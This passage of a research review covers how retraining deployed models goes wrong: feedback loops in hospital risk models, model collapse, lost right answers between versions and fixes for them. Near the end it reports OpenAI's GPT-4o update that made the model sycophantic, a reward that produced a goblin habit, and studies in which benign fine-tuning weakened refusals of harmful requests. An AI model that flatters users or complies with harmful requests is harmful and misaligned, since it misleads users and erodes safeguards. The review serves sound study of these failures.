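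| Answers to mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Manuals for NumPy (software released in 1995) | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Old text helped with mathematics and NumPy, which change slowly, but hurt performance on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, which change quickly. Much of the old text dates from before PyTorch existed. Also, when each month supplied an equal share of the training text, the newest month made up only 1% of it by the hundredth month.

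The best way to retrain depends on the kind of change as well as its speed. A study in the review by Guo and colleagues found that refitting on the previous year's data preserved a model's ranking performance after a hospital changed its record-keeping system. In a simulation where the model's own errors affected later labels, using all past data was safer.

A team can also combine the two approaches by learning the model's weights from a long history and recalibrating its probabilities on recent records. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* tested combinations of update intervals and window lengths. Frequent recalibration gave the best results, and its performance depended least on the interval and the window.

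### What replayed records cannot show

The hospital comparisons used records from patients whose care the models being tested did not influence, so every retraining schedule was tested on the same patients and outcomes. In a working hospital, a forecast of high demand might lead managers to open more beds, and doctors might then admit children they would otherwise have sent home. The next version of the model would then learn from admissions that partly reflected the forecast.

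Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes retraining as a feedback loop between a model and its data. A weekly schedule would bring the model's effects into the training set within days, while a yearly schedule could take many months. A replay cannot show whether the faster loop would correct mistakes sooner or reinforce them. To find out, hospitals would have to use the forecasts, with some retraining often and others rarely, and compare patient outcomes and forecast accuracy.

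## How can retraining teach a model its own mistakes?

A model in use can change what happens to people, and those outcomes become the labels for its next version. The training data can then record a false alarm as a correct prediction, or a successful warning as a false alarm. The replay studies of retraining intervals could not measure either effect.

### How predictions change labels

A wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicted. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intensive-care model that wrongly rates a patient as terminally ill. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the hospital records a death. The next version of the model then learns that similar patients tend to die. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that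 charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

A correct prediction can prevent the outcome it predicts. If a model correctly warns that a patient is deteriorating and doctors save the patient, the hospital records a survivor. The next version of the model then learns to rate those warning signs as less dangerous than they are. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* explains that a new risk score becomes miscalibrated when it replaces one that was already prompting treatment. The new score rates some patients as low-risk because the old score got them treated, so they may no longer get that treatment.

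When a model is retrained, false alarms that came true raise its risk estimates, while prevented deaths lower them. If both happen in one hospital, the overall death rate may barely change even as the labels become less useful. An ordinary search for label errors is unlikely to help, since the hospital has correctly recorded who died. A silent trial, in which the model runs but nobody sees its predictions, cannot reveal the problem either.

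### One cycle of error amplification

Adam and colleagues use the term "error amplification" only for mistakes that become labels, not for prevented outcomes. In their simulation, a patient who would have died anyway keeps the label "died". If the model flags a patient who would have survived, the label changes from "survived" to "died" with probability p. The researchers usually set p to 1, so every false alarm becomes a recorded death. This is a worst case, equivalent to letting the model make every decision by itself.

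Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model's influence, and the model flags 80 of them. If its false positive rate is 19%, it also flags 171 of the 900 who would have survived. All 171 now count as deaths, so the apparent death rate rises from 10% to 27.1%. Measured against the recorded outcomes, the model looks far better than it is:

| | Outcomes without the model's influence | Recorded outcomes |
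|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 271 |
| Precision | 32% (80 of 251) | 100% (251 of 251) |
| Recall | 80% (80 of 100) | 93% (251 of 271) |
| False positive rate | 19% (171 of 900) | 0% (0 of 729) |

Suppose the next version learns to flag patients like those 171, and the developer sets its threshold so that it also flags 19% of the patients who resemble the recorded survivors. Among the next 1,000 similar patients, it would wrongly flag 171 + 0.19 × 729 ≈ 310, and the apparent death rate would reach 41%.

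Adam and colleagues tested the worst case on about 31,000 intensive care records from Boston. Their models predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours. They trained each model on patients from 1996 to 1998, updated it every year and tested it on the following year's patients.

The threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold with a rate of 9% had a lower F1 score at first, but the models that used it ranked patients better on average after 2002. In the worked example, the stricter threshold would create 81 false deaths in the first cycle instead of 171.

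Large models deteriorated more than small ones when there were many false labels. At an initial false positive rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simple model with few weights. At 10%, model size made no clear difference. When the researchers left the labels alone, the network did better than logistic regression once enough data had accumulated, so a test on clean data could lead a team to choose the more vulnerable model. Dropout and weight decay, two standard methods of discouraging memorisation, greatly reduced the damage to the large network.

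### Do more frequent updates make it worse?

A model can learn from corrupted labels at every update. Adam and colleagues found that how updating more often affects this risk depends on whether the team keeps its old data. They compared updates after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 new records, using the intensive-care data and a set of records for predicting people's income.

The interval between updates made no significant difference when each update used all the data collected so far. But frequent updates did significantly more harm than infrequent ones when the models trained only on the latest 5,000 records. The harm appeared only after the original, uncorrupted records were no longer among those 5,000.

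A simplified calculation shows why the old data matters. Suppose a team starts with 5,000 correctly labeled records and each update adds 1,000 new ones, 171 of them with false labels. The table shows the share of false labels in the training set, assuming the model's false positive rate stays the same.

| Updates so far | All data kept | Latest 5,000 records only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 3.4% |
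| 5 | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| 20 | 13.7% | 17.1% |

The false positive rate may rise as each version learns from its predecessor's errors. A team that collects 20,000 new records trains 40 versions if it updates every 500 records, but eight if it updates every 2,500. With a sliding window of recent records, most of those 40 versions train without any of the original, uncorrupted records to limit the errors.

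The researchers shuffled the intensive-care records, which removed any drift, so the experiment measured the harm of frequent updates but not their usual benefit. A hospital whose patient population is changing quickly may still gain from frequent updates. Keeping the older, sound records reduces the risk that retraining will amplify errors, but it also makes the model slower to adapt.

### When a model prevents what it predicts

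In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues mainly simulated the opposite problem, in which successful warnings look like false alarms. They used records of 130,000 intensive care patients in Boston and New York. In their main retraining test, they divided the Boston data into ten periods and, after each one, retrained a model that predicts patients' deaths.

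They varied the effective intervention rate, which is the share of correct warnings that prevent the outcome. At 5%, the lowest rate above zero, one retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors that the model does not flag, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of 39%. For every 900 survivors, that would mean 657 false alarms instead of 504. Performance levelled off after another retraining or two. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining in the version of the study published in 2023.

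A model can also corrupt the labels for a different model. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, which can lead to death. Preventing some injuries also prevented some deaths, so a new model for predicting death had fewer recorded deaths to learn from. Only 18 of 1,074 deaths were removed, but the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

Work at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto suggests much smaller losses. Since October 2020, the hospital has used CHARTwatch, a model that warns of deterioration in patients on medical wards. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025), Colacci, Adam and colleagues reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and asked clinicians about them. Clinicians already expected deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in another 30 and disagreed in 34. They disagreed so often that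 Adam and colleagues' worst-case assumption, that every false alarm becomes an outcome, is unlikely to hold.

The Toronto team then simulated retraining at several effective intervention rates and judged 10% the closest to what they had observed. They estimated that each retraining would change the AUROC by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up. If each retraining lowered the AUROC by 0.01, for example, ten would take it from 0.80 to 0.70.

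The number of prevented outcomes does not explain why the two estimates differ. With 90% recall and a 5% effective intervention rate, Vaid and colleagues' model would prevent about 4.5 of every 100 deaths. In the Toronto simulation, with 70% recall and a 10% rate, the model would prevent about 7 of every 100 outcomes, yet the loss was smaller.

Part of the gap comes from how specificity was measured. Vaid and colleagues reset the threshold after each retraining to catch 90% of deaths, so a few deaths among patients who look healthy can force the threshold down and cause many false alarms. In the same test, the relative loss of AUROC was 9.5%, about a quarter of the 39% loss of specificity. The 39% figure also comes from a single period, and the average loss over all the retrainings at the same intervention rate was 20%.

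Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly rated as safe would die through neglect. Such unexpected deaths would lower the threshold, so they may account for much of the remaining gap. The patients and models also differed. The Toronto estimate is based on observed alerts, which makes it more realistic for that hospital, but 100 alerts are too few to estimate precisely how often a warning prevents harm.

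### When does repeated retraining settle down?

Repeated retraining can reach a stable point, where the model fits the data that its own use produces and further retraining leaves it unchanged. Suppose a bank's customers would default 5% of the time at ordinary interest rates. Higher estimates lead to higher interest rates, so the default rate next year is

next rate = 5% + b × current estimate

where b is the strength of the feedback. If b is 0.5 and the bank starts with an estimate of 5%, retraining gives 7.5%, then 8.75%, and eventually 10%. If b is 1.2, the estimates are 5%, 11%, 18.2% and 26.8%, and they keep rising.

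Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, and β limits how sharply its gradient can change when the data or the model changes. In the bank example with squared error, ε is b and γ/β is 1, so the condition is b < 1.

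If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always 0 when the model's estimate is at least one half and always 1 when it is lower. This would happen if patients survived only when a high risk estimate led to treatment. If the model predicts death, everyone is treated and survives, so the retrained model predicts survival. Nobody is then treated, everyone dies, and the next retraining makes the model predict death again.

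A stable model may still be harmful. The bank's estimate is perfectly accurate when it settles at 10%, but the bank's interest rates cause half of the defaults. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible loss.

Retraining on data that includes prevented outcomes can also produce a stable but misleading model. Suppose untreated patients have a 20% risk of death, and using the model lowers their death rate by half the model's current estimate, in percentage points. If the first estimate is 20%, retraining changes it to 10%, then 15%, then 12.5%, and it eventually settles at about 13.3%. That is the correct death rate for patients treated with the model's help, but it understates the risk of leaving a patient untreated.

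Data that the model does not influence makes convergence easier. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that if at least a share α of the data comes from outside the feedback loop, the limit on ε rises to γ/((1 − α)β). The bank with b = 1.2 could reach a stable estimate if half of its records came from customers whose interest rates did not depend on the model. But if the outside data changes quickly, the stable point moves and retraining has to track it.

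These results are hard to apply directly because a hospital rarely knows how strongly its model affects outcomes, and neural networks generally do not meet the condition on the shape of the loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of the assumptions fails.

### When models label the next training set

Sometimes a model's output becomes a training label without changing anything in the world. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of people who let a model tag their photographs and then post the tagged photographs online, where a developer collects them to train the next version of the model.

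Suppose a dataset contains 67 photos of nurses and 33 of doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always chooses the more likely label will call all of the next 100 people nurses. Adding those labels to the dataset raises the share of nurses from 67% to 83.5%. A model that picks labels at random in the original proportions mislabels more people, but it keeps the share at about 67%.

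Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. If each round adds m items labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the bias never exceeds

((m + k)/m) × δ

where δ is the most that training on the initial amount of data can shift the bias away from that of the training set. If people label half of the new items, the limit is 2δ. If they label a fifth, it is 5δ. A steady supply of human labels therefore keeps the bias bounded, however many times the developer retrains.

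The bound is useful only when δ is small. In a test with CIFAR-type pictures, half of which showed dogs, the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new items. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the training set was growing. In a test on photographs of activities whose labelled subjects were about 70% female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that share reached 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. Here δ was about 20 points, so the bound for the 80% case was 100 points, too large to exclude any outcome.

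How a language model chooses its words matters in the same way. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly fine-tuned a small model on data that included its own sentence completions, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words at random from the likely ones, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable completion.

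### Model collapse

Model collapse is the progressive deterioration of generative models trained on the output of earlier ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which models lose rare kinds of content, and a late stage, in which their output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data. Suppose 1% of a model's sentences use a certain idiom, and a developer trains the next model only on 100 sentences from the first. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them contains the idiom, in which case the new model cannot learn it.

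Keeping the original data prevents this kind of loss. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training data, the models got steadily worse at predicting real test stories. By the eighth generation, one model was writing nonsense words such as "possibilitant". When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, prediction error on real stories stayed level or fell.

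They also analysed a simple linear model. If each generation's output replaces the old data, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, generation i adds an amount proportional to 1/i², because each new output is a smaller share of the data. After 100 generations, the total is 100 times the first generation's error with replacement, but at most about 1.6 times with accumulation. The larger training set explains only part of the difference. If the developer discards the original data but makes each synthetic dataset larger than the last, the total still grows without limit, though only to about five times the first generation's error after 100 generations.

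The language models in these experiments had at most 125 million parameters, and larger language models had written the "original" stories. Keeping the original data also worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

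The two theoretical results can both be true because they use different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays below some limit, even if a model trained on real data alone would do better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can produce a worse final model than training on real data alone. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of them conflicting, and argues that people have exaggerated the threat.

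Later work examines how much real data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that adding a small, fixed share of real data in each generation does not stop collapse, while *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share keeps training stable. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) adds that fresh real data may be necessary in the long run. An archive of human text preserves old knowledge but contains nothing about events since it was collected. To keep a model current, a developer therefore also needs new human text and has to distinguish it from text that models wrote.

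*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tests synthetic data on a larger scale, but for only one round of training. Such a test can show whether synthetic text helps the next model, but not whether errors accumulate over ten rounds.

### Which remedies work?

The most effective remedy that Adam and colleagues tested on the intensive-care data was to leave out every new patient the model had flagged. This removes all the false deaths, and the next version can still learn from the original data and from deaths that the model missed. But it also makes deaths rarer in the new data. In the worked example, dropping the 251 flagged patients leaves 749, of whom 20 died, so the death rate falls from 10% to 2.7%. A model trained mainly on such records would underestimate risk. The researchers measured the remedy by AUROC, which can stay high even when every predicted probability is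 too low.

The Toronto team dropped only the patients who had an alert and then did not deteriorate, and concluded that this may help. This removes patients whose deterioration was prevented, but also ordinary false alarms. Every flagged patient who remains has deteriorated, so the model's next version could overestimate the risk of similar patients.

A more precise approach is to record which patients' predictions doctors acted on and drop only those patients. Vaid and colleagues tested this, and also tried giving the model an extra input showing whether doctors had acted on an earlier prediction. Neither fully restored performance after retraining, and the model tended to rely too heavily on the extra input. The records are still worth keeping, because without them a team that wants to exclude affected patients has to drop everyone with a positive prediction, and it cannot estimate how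 much the model has changed its own data. Developers of generative models can keep similar records. Google researchers watermarked the output of their translation system so they could recognise it in later training data.

Correcting the labels preserves more data, if someone can find the right ones. In the intensive-care simulation, correcting a random half of the false deaths worked better than halving the false positive rate with a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold removes only the borderline mistakes, while random correction also removes some of the most confident ones. A clinician can say afterwards whether a diagnostic test recommended by a model was necessary, but nobody can observe whether a patient who died in palliative care would have survived with treatment. Adam and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of patients and asking clinicians for their opinion on each one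 before and after they see the model's prediction.

Three automatic methods for finding corrupted labels detected randomly flipped labels in the income data better than chance, but were worse at finding labels flipped by the model's own errors. On a set of credit records, none of them found the model's errors better than chance.

A statistical correction can help without identifying individual labels. If false alarms turn a share γ of the negative labels positive, a patient's true risk f becomes an apparent risk of

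(1 − γ)f + γ

With f = 10% and γ = 19%, the formula gives 27.1%, the apparent death rate in the worked example. During training, the developer applies the formula to the model's estimates before comparing them with the recorded labels, so that the unadjusted estimates stay closer to the true risk. The adjustment takes little computing and slowed the deterioration on the intensive-care data, but it helped less on the income data. The formula assumes that every negative label is equally likely to flip, but only the labels of patients the model flags are affected.

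Withholding a model's predictions for a random group of patients gives the clearest evidence of its accuracy. Doctors treat these patients without seeing the predictions, so the model can't affect their outcomes. Comparing predictions with outcomes only among untreated patients is no substitute, because the model influenced who was treated. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens note that a randomised control group allows unbiased evaluation, but that using it alone wastes the data from everyone else. They propose a way to use both groups.

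The drawbacks are small samples and possible harm. Suppose a hospital withholds predictions from 5% of 10,000 patients, and 10% of patients would die without the model's warnings. The group would have 500 patients and about 50 deaths, so an estimated recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That is too little data to retrain a complex model, though it may be enough to recalibrate one. If correct warnings prevent death 10% of the time, withholding them would lead to three or four avoidable deaths (50 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 3.5). A hospital could justify withholding predictions more easily while it was still unsure whether the warnings helped.

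## What goes wrong in an update when the new data are sound?

A new version of a model can get cases wrong that the previous version got right, even if every label it learned from is correct and no earlier model influenced the labels. Its overall score may still rise if it gains more right answers than it loses.

### Counting negative flips

Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly and its replacement answers 850. The replacement gains 90 answers and loses 40:

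| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The 40 lost answers are negative flips. They make up 4% of all the questions, or 5% of those the old version got right, and researchers call both figures the negative flip rate. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) uses the first, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the second. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) counts every changed prediction, including improvements, which would give 13% (130 of 1,000) if these were yes-or-no questions.

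If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, the new one would get 15% of the 800 wrong, which is 120 flips. The actual figure is 40, so the versions mostly fail on the same questions.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases in which both versions are wrong but give different answers. They argue that people learn to work around a model's weaknesses, so a new kind of mistake can surprise them. If the new version gave a different wrong answer to 30 of the 110 questions that both got wrong, this broader rate would be 7%.

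### Why a better model loses right answers

Some flips come from randomness. Training usually starts from random weights or presents the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Suppose 70% of such runs get a certain borderline case right. The chance that the old version is right and the new one wrong is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, even though the data and method are the same.

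Several models can also fit the same data equally well. In a hospital's records, older patients may take more medicines, so one model can predict risk from age and another from the number of medicines. The two models will agree about most patients but disagree about a young person who takes many medicines. Bilionis and colleagues compared models that performed nearly as well as the best one on the same clinical task, and found that pairs of them disagreed on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions.

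Adding correctly labelled examples can make flips more common. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, trained image classifiers on growing sets of labelled photographs. Accuracy rose throughout. The flip rate from one round to the next fell on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) but rose on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). It fell on CIFAR-100 when they used only 5 or 20 of its classes. They suggest that with many classes there are few examples of each, so every new example can shift the boundaries between classes. Uneven class sizes also turned a falling flip rate into a rising one.

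Incremental updates add the risk of forgetting. The same weights produce the answers to old and new cases, but the training loss measures only the new ones, so a step that improves the answers to new cases can make the answers to old ones worse. Training from scratch on all the data avoids this problem, though not the others.

Finally, developers may change what they reward. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer. The new answer was worse than the old one in 19% to 56% of cases, depending on the dataset, the training method and the judge. One trained model avoided directly answering "What are the toughest questions in the world?", a question the earlier version had answered well.

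### How common are flips in language models?

Echterhoff and colleagues studied what happens when a developer replaces the base model behind an application. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one task, in the same way for each old and new base model. The highest flip rate they report is above 60%, but the rates depend heavily on what counts as a flip. In the updates for which they give exact figures, 2% to 12% of all multiple-choice and mathematics questions flipped, as did 33% to 55% of conversation summaries.

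The figures for summarization count a flip whenever a score for word overlap with a human-written summary falls. If two equally good models word their summaries differently, each would score higher about half the time, so the flip rate would be near 50% without any real harm. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, Meta's language models, had a flip rate of 49%, and the average score barely changed.

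The researchers found more flips where the overall gain was smaller. The table gives some of their results in percent. The last column, calculated from their figures, uses the other definition.

| Update and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Flips, share of all cases | Flips, share of those previously right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, everyday situations | 72.7 | 72.9 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
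| Phi 1.5 to 2, everyday situations | 69.8 | 78.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, everyday situations | 32.4 | 69.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Llama 1 to 2, school mathematics | 24.5 | 33.1 | 8.5 | 34.7 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 3.4 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 58.9 |

The update in the last row has the lowest flip rate as a share of all cases, but the highest as a share of the cases the old model got right. Phi 1 solved very few of the mathematics problems, so only a few could flip, but its successor failed more than half of those. Dividing by all cases therefore explains part of the link between large gains and few flips.

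Sheng and Lu examined newer updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their main tests used five pairs of versions. They treated a sixth pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, as an extreme case because the new model was so much stronger. In one problem that the older model got right and the newer one got wrong, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated the weekly total of $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which counts only one weekday and Saturday. Both models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling did not cause the difference.

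They also looked for signals that could warn of a flip when the right answer isn't known. One was the new version's confidence. Others compared the versions, for example by measuring the difference between the probabilities they gave the same text. The table covers the five main pairs.

| Test | Flips, share of those previously right | Most useful warning signal |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | New version's confidence |
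| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29–47% | New version's confidence |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3–24% | New version's confidence |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5–55% | Comparison of text probabilities |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10–25% | Comparison of text probabilities |
| MBPP (programming) | 10–14% | Comparison of text probabilities |

The 55% came from an update of Mistral that raised its MATH score by 1.8 points. Some flips are less serious than they look. The models scored little better than chance on GPQA, so many of the answers "lost" there were probably lucky guesses. Small gains also did not always come with many flips. On GSM8K, the update with the smallest gain had the lowest flip rate, because the old model already solved about 90% of the problems and the new one made few mistakes.

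No signal worked everywhere, and the best one varied with both the update and the test. Combining signals rarely helped. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence separated flips from retained answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions the old version had answered correctly. Once a model is in use, nobody knows which questions those are. Across all questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because a model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong.

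### Stability and fairness in a clinical model

Bilionis and colleagues tested model updates on the records of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their logistic regression model predicts whether a patient will have a high-risk week, meaning one with more than three episodes of very high blood sugar that each last at least three hours. They divided each of four datasets into six periods, with different patients in each period, and compared four ways of updating the model from one period to the next.

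They measured accuracy by AUROC and fairness partly by the gap in recall between two groups of patients. To measure arbitrariness, they retrained the model on random resamples of the same data and checked how often the resulting models' predictions disagreed. The ranges below cover comparisons by sex, age, family income and carers' education.

| Training data for each update | AUROC | Gap in recall between groups | Arbitrariness |
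|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.59–0.62 | 0.16–0.25 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Newest period only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.13–0.20 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.13–0.17 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.07–0.08 |

Training on the newest period alone was hardly better than leaving the model unchanged. The random sample did better because it included patients from every earlier period. It was about the same size as one period, so a shortage of records does not explain the newest period's poor result. Using all the records added little accuracy but made the predictions less arbitrary.

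Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on the newest period consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their figures support this for age but not for sex, where that method had the smallest gap in recall (0.13).

Between successive model versions, 0% to 7% of predictions changed, in either direction. For 5.4% of patients from lower-income families and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, more than a fifth of predictions changed. The same was true for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones. These gaps did not always show up in overall accuracy. Each dataset had only 99 to 181 patients, so a difference of one percentage point is about one child, and the gaps are a reason to check other models rather than firm evidence of a general pattern.

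### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can also remove good behaviour that the team never measured. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

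The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can accurately record what people liked, but people sometimes like an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

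The update passed its tests because none of them measured sycophancy. Scores on OpenAI's standard test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, early use had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which it could do because that version was still available. The restoration took about 24 hours.

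A later fault grew too slowly to prompt a quick withdrawal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had caused the habit by giving higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, but the habit spread to answers given without the personality. OpenAI then reused some of the models' answers as training examples, which can reinforce such habits. A gradual change like this can look harmless when each version is compared only with the one before it.

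### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later training on unrelated material can partly undo this. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

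The effect depended on the type of data and on the model. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training on 1,600 examples of general instructions and answers, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the dataset and the random seed. After the same amount of training on mathematics or medical questions, it complied with at most 1.4%. But training on mathematics raised compliance in another model, OLMo 2 13B, by 23 to 35 percentage points.

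Changing only the random seed shifted compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, compliance crossed the 10-point threshold with some seeds but not with others. A safety test of one training run is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the data and settings are identical.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of safety to forgetting. Cao and colleagues tested one version of this idea by training a simple classifier on each original model's internal activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. With activations taken at the end of the request, the classifier still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions. With activations taken just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median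 of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

The fine-tuned models thus still carried the information that a request was harmful, but refused less often. This fits an explanation listed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The models may still have forgotten something in a looser sense, by losing the habit of refusing while keeping the ability to recognise harm. The classifier also cannot show whether a model uses the information that its internal numbers contain.

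### Remedies and their price

Ensembles reduce the part of the problem that comes from chance. In the borderline case that 70% of training runs get right, a majority vote of five independently trained models would be right about 84% of the time. The chance of a negative flip between two such ensembles is 0.84 × 0.16, or about 13%, down from 21%. This requires running five models instead of one. If only half of the runs get a case right, voting doesn't help.

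Distillation trains the new version partly to imitate the old one's outputs. When it is applied to every case, it also discourages the new version from improving on the old one's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared this with a selective method, which imitates the old version only where the new one seems to be doing worse. In 22 comparisons across datasets, training methods and judges, imitating the old version everywhere increased the flip rate in eight, while the selective method reduced it in all 22. However, the selective method needs a reliable way to tell during training which answer is better.

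Replay of old examples, which limited forgetting in monthly updates of language models, can also protect safety behaviour. Alssum and colleagues tested several ways to do this during fine-tuning, and the best combined replay with distillation. It minimises

loss on new data + λ · (average of ‖f(x) − z‖²)

Here x is a stored harmful request, z is the list of raw scores that the original safe model gave to possible next words, and f(x) is the new model's list. A larger λ keeps the new model closer to the old one but limits how much it can learn. Across three tasks and three model families, this method let fewer harmful requests succeed than ordinary fine-tuning did, while preserving performance on the new task. The developer has to keep suitable old examples and use computing time on them at every update. A hospital may not be allowed to store old patient records for this purpose.

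Echterhoff and colleagues propose a compatibility adapter. It starts as a copy of the new version's task adapter and trains further on the same task. It learns to match the new version wherever it predicts the next word correctly, and the old version elsewhere. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter reduced flips on questions about everyday situations from 10.3% to 6.1% of all cases. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some flips disappeared because the model made fewer mistakes.

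The adapter worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it lowered the mathematics score by three points and barely reduced flips. Training the adapter requires holding both versions in memory, though running the finished model takes no more resources than before. The researchers did not test the adapter on updates that change the model's vocabulary, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

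A team can also keep the old version running and send it the cases that seem most likely to flip. In the example with 1,000 questions, sending 100 at random to the old version would repair about 4 of the 40 flips but undo about 9 of the 90 gains. If the team used a warning signal to choose the questions and repaired 12 flips, this would help only if it undid fewer than 12 gains. That is hard because many signals detect any change, good or bad.

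Sheng and Lu tried this in three trials, sending 10% of cases to the old version. Signals that compared the two versions caught 27% to 31% of the flips, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one trial, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. The 1.8-point gain was three of 164 programming problems, and they had chosen the signal after seeing the results. With this method, a team also has to maintain two models and, for some signals, run both on every case.

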